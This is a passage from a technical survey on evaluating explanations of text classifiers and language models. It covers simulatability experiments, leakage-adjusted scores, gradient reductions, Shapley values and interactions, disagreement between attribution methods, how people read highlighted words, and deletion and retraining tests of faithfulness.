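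One of Nguyen's cases shows how an explanation can be accurate and still mislead. The network wrongly classified a negative review as positive, and the deletion-based method highlighted "quentin" and "clint" along with words such as "unhappy" and "hair". The network had learned from the reviews in its training data to associate the two names with praise. The highlights did not show this association, and most workers guessed wrong.

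Nguyen's workers saw an explanation of the prediction they had to guess. Highlighting "funniest" and "hilarious" in a review strongly suggests that the network classified it as positive, so the imaginary method from task 2 would probably do well here too. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent this. In the forward version, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Since the explanations concerned other inputs, they could not reveal the answers. In the counterfactual version, participants predicted the output for an edited input before and after seeing an explanation of the original prediction, and half of the edits changed the model's output. The forward test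 contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions for each class, so a participant who always gave the true label would be right only half the time.

Under these conditions, most of the benefit disappeared. The participants were 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses. On film reviews, they predicted about 63% of outputs correctly without explanations. The five methods changed this by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The margins of error were roughly 9 to 13 points in either direction, however, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit for text. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on a table of personal data used to predict income. Explanations that showed a similar stored example raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests, across text and tables combined. *Explain, Edit, and Understand*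 (2021) cites a similar result from another field, in which highlighting regions of an image did not help people predict the outputs of a model that answers questions about pictures.

Hase and Bansal analysed some of the failures. For the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", one method gave the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for the positive prediction. The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and changed others, and the prediction became negative. The explanation may have been true, but it applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not help with the edited one.

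They also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. An explanation that combined several methods received some of the best ratings without clearly improving anyone's predictions. These results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement. Simulation partly escapes that objection because participants' predictions, unlike their opinions of an explanation, can be checked against the model.

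### Explanations that give the answer away

When the simulator is asked about the same input that the explanation covers, the easiest way to help it is to state the output. "The answer is B because B is correct" lets the simulator predict the output perfectly but doesn't explain why the model chose B. This problem is most obvious when explanations are written in ordinary sentences. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied such explanations using a language model, T5, as the simulator.

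They could not simply discard explanations that leak the answer. T5 could guess the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of human explanations on one dataset of commonsense questions and about 97% on e-SNLI. Good explanations normally point towards a conclusion. Hase and colleagues therefore sort the explanations into those that leak the answer and those that do not, measure the gain in accuracy within each group, and average the two gains:

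$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

The gain is the simulator's accuracy with both the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 0.70 to 1.00, while the other 10 lower it from 0.60 to 0.40. Overall, accuracy with explanations is 0.94 and the gain is 0.25. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) gives the two groups' gains equal weight, so it is only (0.30 − 0.20)/2 = 0.05.

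The adjustment also reversed the ranking of real explanations from a model and from people. On the commonsense questions, one model explained its answers after choosing them, and with these explanations the simulator predicted 92.3% of the model's answers. With human explanations, it predicted 90.1% of the people's answers. After adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 percentage points and the human ones 14.7.

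Task 2 of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tests for leakage as Hase and colleagues define it, because participants guess the predicted class from the fragments alone. People also seem to prefer explanations that leak. When crowd workers rated the written explanations, their ratings followed leakage more closely than they followed the simulator's accuracy with both the input and the explanation.

The adjusted score depends on how well T5 stands in for a person. Three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 items. Their judgements of leakage correlated with T5's at 0.53, but the effects of individual explanations on them and on T5 correlated at only 0.29. Some explanations that confused T5 did not confuse the researchers.

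Counterfactual simulation avoids the problem in another way. The simulator already has the model's answer to the original question, whether or not it also gets the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats that answer adds no information.

### Language models in place of people

Human simulators are slow and expensive, and their results are noisy. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces them with a small model trained for the prediction task, and compares it with Hase and Bansal's participants:

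| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 100 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Anchors (a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction) | 89.2% | 94.7% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 85.7% | 70.7% |

The ranking is the same, but LIME's perfect score is suspicious. The agent received the explanation of each case whose output it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal had taken care to avoid. LIME's weights come from a linear model that approximates the classifier's output, so the agent may have learnt to predict that output by adding them up. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) also trains an agent on a classifier's outputs and gives it explanations of the test cases.

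More recent work uses large language models as simulators, which need no special training for the task but have extensive knowledge of their own. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined ConSim, a 2025 procedure in which a language model reads explanations of a classifier and then predicts its outputs on new texts. They balanced the test so that the classifier was right on half the texts, which means a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. A score of 0.7 means that they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts are difficult for both.

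Explanations improved predictions only slightly for three of the four simulators, and tended to make them worse for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. Explanations with different content sometimes led to the same score. When the classifier had to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described the main feature for dentists with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as a feature that counted against dentists. Both led to an average score of 0.712. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves. The clearest gains came with emotion labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is harder.

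ConSim's remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn from the explanations what each label means. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that gives the name of the predicted class as its reason. From it, the simulator can learn that Class_0 means "surgeon", but not how the classifier recognises surgeons. It still outscored every other concept-based method they tested. This empty explanation is similar to the imaginary method from task 2, but simpler. They recommend including such a baseline whenever the class names are hidden. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

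Leakage makes an empty explanation look useful, whereas a simulator that can solve the task by itself makes a good explanation look useless, because the simulator does nearly as well without the explanation. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns the simulator that predicting the correct answer will not work, since the model under study makes mistakes. Such warnings may not be enough. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told their simulators to imitate the classifier, scores generally fell.

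Several studies from 2026 apply counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write for their own answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the simulator predicts the answer to an altered question twice, once with the explanation and once without it. The protocol covers both self-written reasons and relevance scores put into words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses human participants as well as language models. It describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness but uses it to measure usefulness, which is the safer interpretation.

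Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the stronger claim that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease. The altered questions were real cases from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, so they avoided the unnatural inputs that random edits produce. Five language models acted as simulators, and some of these were also among the 18 being tested. Because a simulator that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

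$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, a rise in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86 gives a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to gains of 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy.

Their most useful control replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. If the simulators benefited only from a sensible argument for the answer, the source should not matter. But a model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contained information about the particular model and not just about the question, which task 2 could not show.

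But for 5% to 15% of the question pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

Not every study has reproduced this positive result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a counterfactual test of two Qwen models with five simulators, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations gave the simulators no advantage over the transcript alone. Training intended to improve the explanations made them help the weak simulators but hurt the strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers,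 and these were often false. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. The opposite effects on weak and strong simulators also show that a simulation score depends on which simulator is used. A weak simulator can gain from an explanation that contains errors if its own guesses would have been worse.

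## What a heatmap leaves out

Many of the people in these experiments had only the information shown by highlighted words, and a heatmap contains far less information than the calculation behind it. With a gradient method, a program reduces the hundreds of numbers in each word's gradient to one relevance score, then converts that score into a colour, losing information at both steps.

### From a gradient to a colour

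There are three common ways to reduce a gradient to a single score. A program can take its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. It can simply add the numbers up. Or it can take the dot product of the gradient with the word's embedding, as in the formula given earlier. Suppose a word has the embedding (−0.5, 0.3, 0.4), and its gradient for the label "positive" is (0.6, −0.2, 0.1):

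| Reduction | Calculation | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | √(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01) | 0.64 | The steepest rate at which a small change to the embedding could raise the output |
| Sum | 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 | 0.50 | The rate of change if every number in the embedding rose equally |
| Dot product | −0.30 − 0.06 + 0.04 | −0.32 | The rate of change if the whole embedding grew in proportion |

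The sum makes this word look like evidence for the label, while the dot product makes the word look like evidence against it. The L2 norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word is evidence for or against the label.

Sushil and colleagues found the same reversal in a document from their constructed clinical dataset. The task was to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the network correctly classified the document as not septic. The document mentioned "altered mental status" and "hyperglycemia", which count as signs of inflammation under the labelling rule. But the rule also requires an infection that the text does not negate, and the document contained the phrase "paracentesis negative for infection". With the dot product, "negative" and "infection" counted in favour of "not septic" and the signs of inflammation counted against it, which is consistent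 with the rule. With the sum, these directions were reversed. Sushil and colleagues report that the two reductions often gave the same word opposite signs.

They preferred the dot product, partly because its scores looked intuitive, but acknowledged that one document and one network were not enough to decide. The dot product also did better in a comparison across many documents. But that comparison ranked words by the size of their scores and ignored the signs, so it did not test which reduction gets the direction right.

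There is reason to distrust the sign of the sum, because it depends partly on how the network happens to store its embeddings, which can change without affecting its predictions. If an engineer flipped the sign of the first number in every word's embedding, and of every weight that multiplies that number, the two changes would cancel out and the network would give exactly the same outputs. But the gradient in our example would become (−0.6, −0.2, 0.1), and its sum would change from 0.5 to −0.7. The L2 norm and the dot product would stay the same.

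Researchers also have to decide whether to compute the gradient of the label's raw score or of its final probability. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) combined these choices and tested six versions of the plain gradient method alone.

Converting scores to colours removes their scale. A program normally stretches the scores to fit the available range of colours. If it does this separately for each text, the top word gets the darkest colour whether its score is 0.9 or 0.09, and a reader can't compare colours between texts. Using one scale for a whole collection avoids this problem, but the reader still has to estimate a number from a shade.

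### Different rules with the same heatmap

Even exact scores would not show how words combine. Suppose a hospital's classifier flags the note "Fever and infection on admission" as possible sepsis, and that only "fever" and "infection" affect its output. The classifier might require both words, or either might be enough. A doctor would want to know which, because if either is enough, the classifier would also flag a note that mentions only a fever.

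Many explanation methods are based on the Shapley value, a way of dividing a payoff among players in game theory. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) describe the calculation in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. A program starts with no words, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the model's output. It repeats this for every possible order, and a word's Shapley value is the average change it makes across all the orders.

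With two words there are only two orders. If the classifier requires both, whichever word arrives second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each word arrives second in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. If either word is enough, whichever arrives first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each word arrives first in one of the two orders, so each again has a value of ½. A third classifier, which adds half a point for each word independently, gives the same result:

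| Classifier | Output for neither word | Output for one word | Output for both words | Shapley value of each word | Fall when one word is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires both words | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Requires either word | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Adds half a point per word | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

A heatmap of Shapley values would be identical for all three classifiers, but deleting one word at a time distinguishes them. Removing either word lowers the output from 1 to 0 under the first rule but changes nothing under the second, because the other word is still there.

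Deletion is not a better score in general, because it cannot distinguish the classifier that requires either word from one that flags every note. Deleting one word causes no fall in either case. Shapley values can distinguish the two, since they would all be zero for the classifier that flags every note. But any method that returns one number per word will give the same numbers for some classifiers that behave differently.

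The Shapley values hide the combination because they must add up to the total change in the output. When an effect requires several words together, the calculation has to divide it among them, and *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) shows that each word gets an equal share. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example in which the output is X₁ + 2X₂X₃, every input equals 1 and the average of each input is 0. All three inputs have a Shapley value of 1. But setting X₂ or X₃ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting X₁ to zero lowers it by only 1. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot show whether features reinforce or duplicate one another.

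### The case for rules, and for heatmaps

Sushil and colleagues make this objection to heatmaps in general. They also object that a heatmap with many coloured words is hard to read. Each document in their clinical dataset has 17 sentences, so a reader may have to compare words that are far apart.

They propose rules over skipgrams, which here are sequences of up to four words that can skip up to two others, so "no infection" matches "no signs of infection". A program scores each skipgram by averaging the dot-product scores of its words, then sorts the scores into five levels from strongly negative to strongly positive, with zero for an absent skipgram. A second program learns rules that predict the network's output from these levels. One rule predicts "septic" when "infection", "hyperglycemia" and "altered" are all strongly positive and phrases such as "no infection" are absent.

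A heatmap could colour the three words, but it would not show that the rule requires all of them. It also could not show the part of the rule about absent phrases, because it can only colour words in the text. The skipgrams matter too, because when Sushil and colleagues used single words instead, one of their rules gave "no" a strongly positive score without showing what it negated.

But their approach does not measure interactions directly. Averaging the scores of "no" and "infection" does not show what the two words do together. The program that learns the rules chooses the combinations that best predict the network's output, and the network may combine the words differently. The rules can also become hard to read. The program produced 196 of them for one classifier of real hospital notes.

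Heatmaps are more useful for finding individual words that a classifier should not rely on than for finding grammatical rules. Bastings and colleagues argue that scores for words naturally suit cues that consist of words. For example, classifiers of toxic comments often depend too heavily on words for social identities, and a developer who saw such a word highlighted in a dark colour would know what to investigate. But they would struggle to infer a grammatical rule, such as one about where a certain kind of phrase occurs, from a dozen highlights.

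Many real cues fall between these extremes. Bastings and colleagues cite evidence that when a film review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", sentiment classifiers trained on such reviews largely ignored the rest of the text. The number 3 alone is not a sign of a bad review, and the order and closeness of the words matter. If a heatmap coloured the whole phrase, readers could probably guess the cue because they know what such ratings mean, but a cue that made no sense to people would be much harder to find.

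### Scores for pairs and spans

Researchers have tried to repair word-level explanations by scoring combinations. For two words a and b, Dhamdhere and colleagues start from this quantity, where F is the classifier's output for the words in brackets:

$$\delta_{ab} = F(a,b) - F(a) - F(b) + F(\varnothing)$$

The interaction score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the classifier that requires both "fever" and "infection", 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the one that needs only one of them, and 0 for the one that adds half a point per word. The score therefore distinguishes all three. Dhamdhere and colleagues expect negation to appear in the same way, as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies.

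In a longer text, the interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present, so the method has to average over many cases. Suppose a classifier flags any note that contains at least two of three warning words. Part of the rule for the clinical dataset of Sushil and colleagues is similar, requiring at least two signs of inflammation. Any pair of warning words has an interaction of 1 when the third is absent, because both are needed, and −1 when the third is present, because either is enough. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, averages these values to zero, which makes it look as if the words don't interact. The index that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose gives each pair ⅓. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) uses rules of this kind to criticise both measures, the older one for missing the interaction and the newer one for failing to show its sign.

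Pair scores are also difficult to display, because a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs. The exact calculation covers every subset of the words, which makes it slow, so Dhamdhere and colleagues measured interactions only among the words with high individual scores. This shortcut could miss a word whose individual score is low because its effects in different combinations cancel out.

Sun also describes explanations that link pairs of spans (continuous runs of words) instead of pairs of words. A program treats the words as points in a network, links them according to their interaction scores and looks for closely connected groups. When a fact-checking model compares a claim with its evidence, the explanation might link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County". This is easier to read than separate links between single words, such as "USA" and "California". In Sun's comparison,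 span explanations did best on most of the properties tested, but there was still a trade-off between their comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness, and their agreement with human marks, which measures plausibility.

A single heatmap has to compress even more information for a large language model, which makes a new prediction for every token of its answer, than for a classifier, which makes one prediction per text. A 200-token answer could therefore have 200 heatmaps, and merging them would hide which part of the answer each input word affected. Sun notes that researchers have recently adapted the standard scoring methods to such models. Sun also studied whether highlights can show if a model has used a document supplied with the question. In an artificial version of this task, highlights that scored well for faithfulness did not necessarily show this reliably.

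### Disagreement between methods

The choice of method matters because different methods often produce different heatmaps. Bastings and colleagues applied four methods to the same sentence and BERT-based sentiment classifier. The word "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence according to the L2 norm of the gradient, and the lowest according to both the dot product and LIME. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at many points between a neutral baseline and the actual text, put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked certain names to a label would not know whether this example supported the suspicion.

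The missing sign may explain part of this disagreement. The L2 norm and the dot product start from the same gradient, so a word that counts strongly against the label can have a large L2 norm and a very low dot product. The middling score from integrated gradients is harder to reconcile with the others.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, measured disagreement on a larger scale. They used Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of words and checks whether two methods rank them in the same order. Tau is 1 if the methods agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. A tau of 0.1 means that they agree on about 55% of pairs. Neely and colleagues explained predictions on five datasets by two kinds of network: DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. They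 trained each network three times per dataset and explained 500 texts each time. The table gives the lowest and highest average tau across the five datasets:

| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.00 to 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| LIME and attention | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
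| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their rankings for DistilBERT had little in common. Each agreed much better with the method it was built on (integrated gradients for Grad-SHAP, DeepLIFT for Deep-SHAP).

These figures can exaggerate the difference a reader would see. Tau gives the same weight to every pair of words, including pairs with scores near zero, whose order hardly matters. For one film-review sentence, the average tau between the methods was only 0.01, although nearly all of them highlighted "technically". The "eastwood" example is more serious because the methods disagree about which words belong at the top.

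In an influential 2019 paper, Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not an explanation, partly because its rankings correlate poorly with those of other methods. Neely and colleagues wanted to test this common way of judging attention weights, because poor correlation can't count against attention in particular if the other methods also disagree with each other.

High correlation would not prove much either. The methods that agree most strongly in the table share most of their calculation, so they can also share its errors. Two programs that both added up the numbers in the gradient would agree perfectly about the clinical document and both get the signs backwards. Neely and colleagues conclude that without an independent ground truth, correlation shows only that two rankings are similar. They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human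 intuition for the task. This would help in choosing a plausible explanation, but it is open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people cannot judge faithfulness.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. The Shapley and deletion scores for "fever" and "infection" differed because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between methods to choices such as what it means for a word to be absent and which baseline to compare the text with. They argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense until someone specifies these assumptions, and that researchers should report them with every heatmap. This is good advice, but users still need to know which assumptions fit their question. The developer in the "eastwood" example, for instance, wants to know whether the name affects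 the prediction, and must work out which set of assumptions would answer that.

### How people read coloured words

Even when the scores are right, people may misread them. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this by asking 50 crowd workers to read 150 short review sentences with words shaded in red. The workers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random and did not come from a real model. Schuff and colleagues then used a statistical model to find what besides colour influenced the 7,500 ratings.

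Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the heatmaps. But several irrelevant factors also affected the ratings. They rose with word length, up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They were lower in longer sentences and rose as the session went on. For the same shade, workers gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, which suggests that they mixed their own judgement of importance with the importance shown in the heatmap. One worker doubted that a full stop could matter and rated it 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

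Word length, sentence length and time also affected the ratings of 25 German speakers who read German sentences for a supposed fact-checking model. In a third study, with 60 participants, Schuff and colleagues replaced the random shades with real scores from integrated gradients. Word length still influenced the ratings, but neither sentence length nor time had a significant effect.

The third study also tested two remedies. Bar charts above the words removed the effect of word length, since each bar had the same width. Adjusting the colours to counteract the biases found in the first study removed the drift over time but introduced a different distortion related to word length. Most of the other biases remained under both remedies.

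People also read a word's colour in relation to the words beside it. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed the answers of 64 participants who saw random shades and 36 who saw scores from SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. With random shades, a word's rating moved towards the shade of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase, so "York" could seem more important after a dark "New". When neighbouring words were unrelated, a word seemed less important beside a darker one.

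The evidence for some of these effects was fairly weak, with p-values just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern also changed with the SHAP scores, where the influence within phrases came from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues present the study only as proof that such effects can occur, but it led them to question whether explanations should score words one at a time when people read them in phrases. Colouring "New York" as a unit would avoid the problem for the reader, but the method would then need a score for the phrase. Adding the two words' scores would not be enough, because the total would be the same whether the classifier needed both words or only one.

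## Deleting words and watching the prediction

If relevance scores are faithful, deleting the highest-scored words should change a prediction more than deleting the lowest-scored ones. A program can check this with only the model, a text and the scores. Deletion has become the most common automated test of faithfulness because it needs neither human judges nor marked words.

### The test step by step

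The program ranks the words by relevance score, deletes the top few, runs the model on the remaining text and records how far the probability of the original label falls. It can also do the reverse and keep only the top words. These two runs give comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues define as follows:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_R)$$

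Here p is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicted for the full text x, and R is the set of selected words. The text without those words is x∖R, and the text with only those words is x_R. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

Both scores depend on how many words R contains, so a fair comparison gives every method the same number. DeYoung and colleagues average over several sizes, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. Another option is to delete the words one at a time until none are left, and measure the area under the resulting curve. If the text has n words and pₖ is the probability after k deletions, the area is

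$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

A low area means that the probability fell early, so lower is better.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "Slow service, superb food" positive, and an explanation ranks the words in the order "superb", "food", "service", "slow". The probabilities below are invented:

| Words deleted | Text left | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
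| 0 | Slow service, superb food | 0.80 |
| 1 | Slow service, food | 0.30 |
| 2 | Slow service | 0.10 |
| 3 | Slow | 0.15 |
| 4 | (nothing) | 0.50 |

If R is the top two words, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The area under the curve is (0.55 + 0.20 + 0.125 + 0.325)/4 = 0.30. A second explanation might rank "food" ahead of "superb". If deleting "food" alone lowers the probability only to 0.75, the second explanation's area is 0.41, which is worse. Its comprehensiveness is still 0.70, because both explanations have the same top two words.

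Sufficiency can be negative. If the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.98 when it sees only "superb food", sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.98 = −0.18. This is a better score than the 0 the explanation would get if those two words reproduced the original 0.80. The explanation scores better because it omits "slow service", which the classifier counted against the label. But a user who wants to know why the classifier was only 80% sure would need to see "slow service".

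### The test on large language models

Large language models produce long answers instead of single labels, so researchers often delete whole sentences from the prompt and measure the probability that the model would still generate its original answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, ran this test on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They replaced the highest-scoring prompt sentence with end-of-text tokens, recorded the probability of the original output, repeated this with the next-highest sentence, and so on, then measured the area under the probability curve.

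Walker and Ewetz tested whether an explanation improves when it follows influence through the model's intermediate reasoning. Most existing methods score only the direct effect of each prompt sentence on the answer. Theirs also counts the effect a prompt sentence has through earlier generated sentences. On questions that require several steps, this lowered the average area for one perturbation method from 0.341 to 0.307 with Llama 3 8B, and from 0.305 to 0.230 with Qwen 3 8B. It improved the score in all 80 comparisons in their main results, across five scoring methods, three datasets and two versions of the deletion measure.

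A company that sells access to a model may not reveal any probabilities, so researchers can compare only the texts the model writes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* adapts the two scores to this case. The model writes one new answer from the selected prompt sentences alone and another from the remaining sentences. A second program measures how well each new answer preserves a chosen sentence from the original answer. Here "comprehensiveness" means how much of that sentence is preserved when the selected prompt sentences are removed, so a lower value is better, whereas a higher value is better in DeYoung and colleagues' version. Even a perfect selection may not bring the score near zero, because the model can write a plausible answer from what it learnt in training.

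Researchers can run deletion tests on ordinary classifiers with ready-made software. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) offers eight explanation methods and four measures of faithfulness, which all work by damaging the input and rerunning the model. In its example with film reviews, DeepLIFT did best overall on these measures, while SHAP best matched the words that people had marked.

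### Lost evidence or damaged text

A reviewer would not normally write "Slow service, food", so this input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts the model was trained on. The probability may have fallen from 0.80 to 0.30 because "superb" was deleted, but also because the remaining text is strange. Poerner and colleagues rejected deletion tests for this reason.

If careless, ungrammatical reviews in the training data were nearly always complaints, a classifier might lean towards "negative" whenever a sentence is ungrammatical. Deleting "the" from a well-written positive review would then lower the predicted probability of "positive", and an explanation that gave "the" a high score would do well on the test. The drop is real, but it shows how the classifier treats ungrammatical sentences, not what it relied on in the original review, which had none.

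*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) makes a more general version of this objection. Training shapes a network's behaviour on texts like those in its training data, but on very different inputs the behaviour also depends on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights. Two networks could therefore agree on every ordinary review but react differently to "Slow service, food", and the same explanation would get different scores for each. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the network learnt, not its starting weights.

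Comparing each explanation with random deletions helps only partly. If deleting two random words lowers the predicted probability by about 0.1, a researcher can subtract that amount from the drop each explanation produces. But losing a verb usually damages a sentence more than losing an adverb, so an explanation method that favours verbs would still have an unfair advantage.

A program can also replace the words instead of leaving a gap. Sarpong and Commey describe three ways to do this: inserting a fixed neutral value, averaging the results over values drawn from other inputs, or averaging only over values that fit the rest of the text. The third option keeps the text natural, but it requires an estimate of which words are likely in each context. It can also restore the evidence that the test is meant to remove. If the program replaces "superb" with "excellent", the probability may hardly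 change even though the classifier relied on "superb". Sarpong and Commey point out that the second and third options give the same result only when the features are independent, and words in a sentence depend on each other.

The end-of-text marker that Walker and Ewetz use has a similar problem. A model that has learnt that this marker separates documents might pay less attention to everything before it, including sentences that are still in the prompt. They do not test for this. ReAGent, one of the explanation methods they compare, instead uses a language model to suggest replacement words, to avoid unnatural inputs.

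Dhaini and colleagues avoid complete deletion because earlier work found that it measures faithfulness inaccurately. Their "soft" versions of the two scores randomly erase some of the numbers in each word's embedding. Soft sufficiency keeps more of the numbers for words with high relevance scores, and soft comprehensiveness erases more of them. Both use the size of the relevance scores as well as their order, and neither needs a cut-off. This damages the input less than complete deletion does, but the input is still abnormal because most models are not trained on partly erased embeddings.

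### Retraining and training on masked texts

If a model is trained on texts with gaps, the gaps are no longer unusual input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, applied this idea to images in a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They removed the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest in each training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. If the method had found the important pixels, the new network should do badly.

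Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, and only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates clearly did better. The experiment also showed how misleading deletion can be without retraining. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a newly trained network still correctly classified over 60% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. Most of the information was therefore still available, so a steep fall in the original network's accuracy would largely have reflected its unfamiliarity with such images.

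However, the retrained network can use whatever evidence is left, including evidence that the original ignored. Suppose nearly every positive review contains both "superb" and "delicious", and the original classifier uses only "superb". A faithful explanation would mark "superb", but after its removal a new classifier would learn to use "delicious" and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a correct explanation a bad score. The new network might also learn to predict the label from the pattern of gaps, which would keep accuracy high even after important words were deleted.

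Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Their recursive version masks a small share of the words, trains a new model, computes new relevance scores for that model, and then masks the next share. In the example, the second round would find and mask "delicious", so accuracy would finally fall. They tested four explanation methods on eight datasets and found no general ranking, because each method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

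The recursive test still evaluates a series of new models rather than the one a company may already be using. It also requires a lot of computation, since testing nine methods at five levels of masking, with three training runs each, would mean training 135 models.

Hase, Xie and Bansal propose changing the original model's training instead. They add texts with missing words to its training data, so the model under test has already seen such inputs and needs no replacement. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) develop a similar approach in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masking a random share of the words in some of the texts during the final stage of training. They applied this to 16 datasets and used statistical tests to check that masked texts were no longer out-of-distribution. On the resulting models, explanation methods that work by masking words became consistently more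 faithful by the deletion test.

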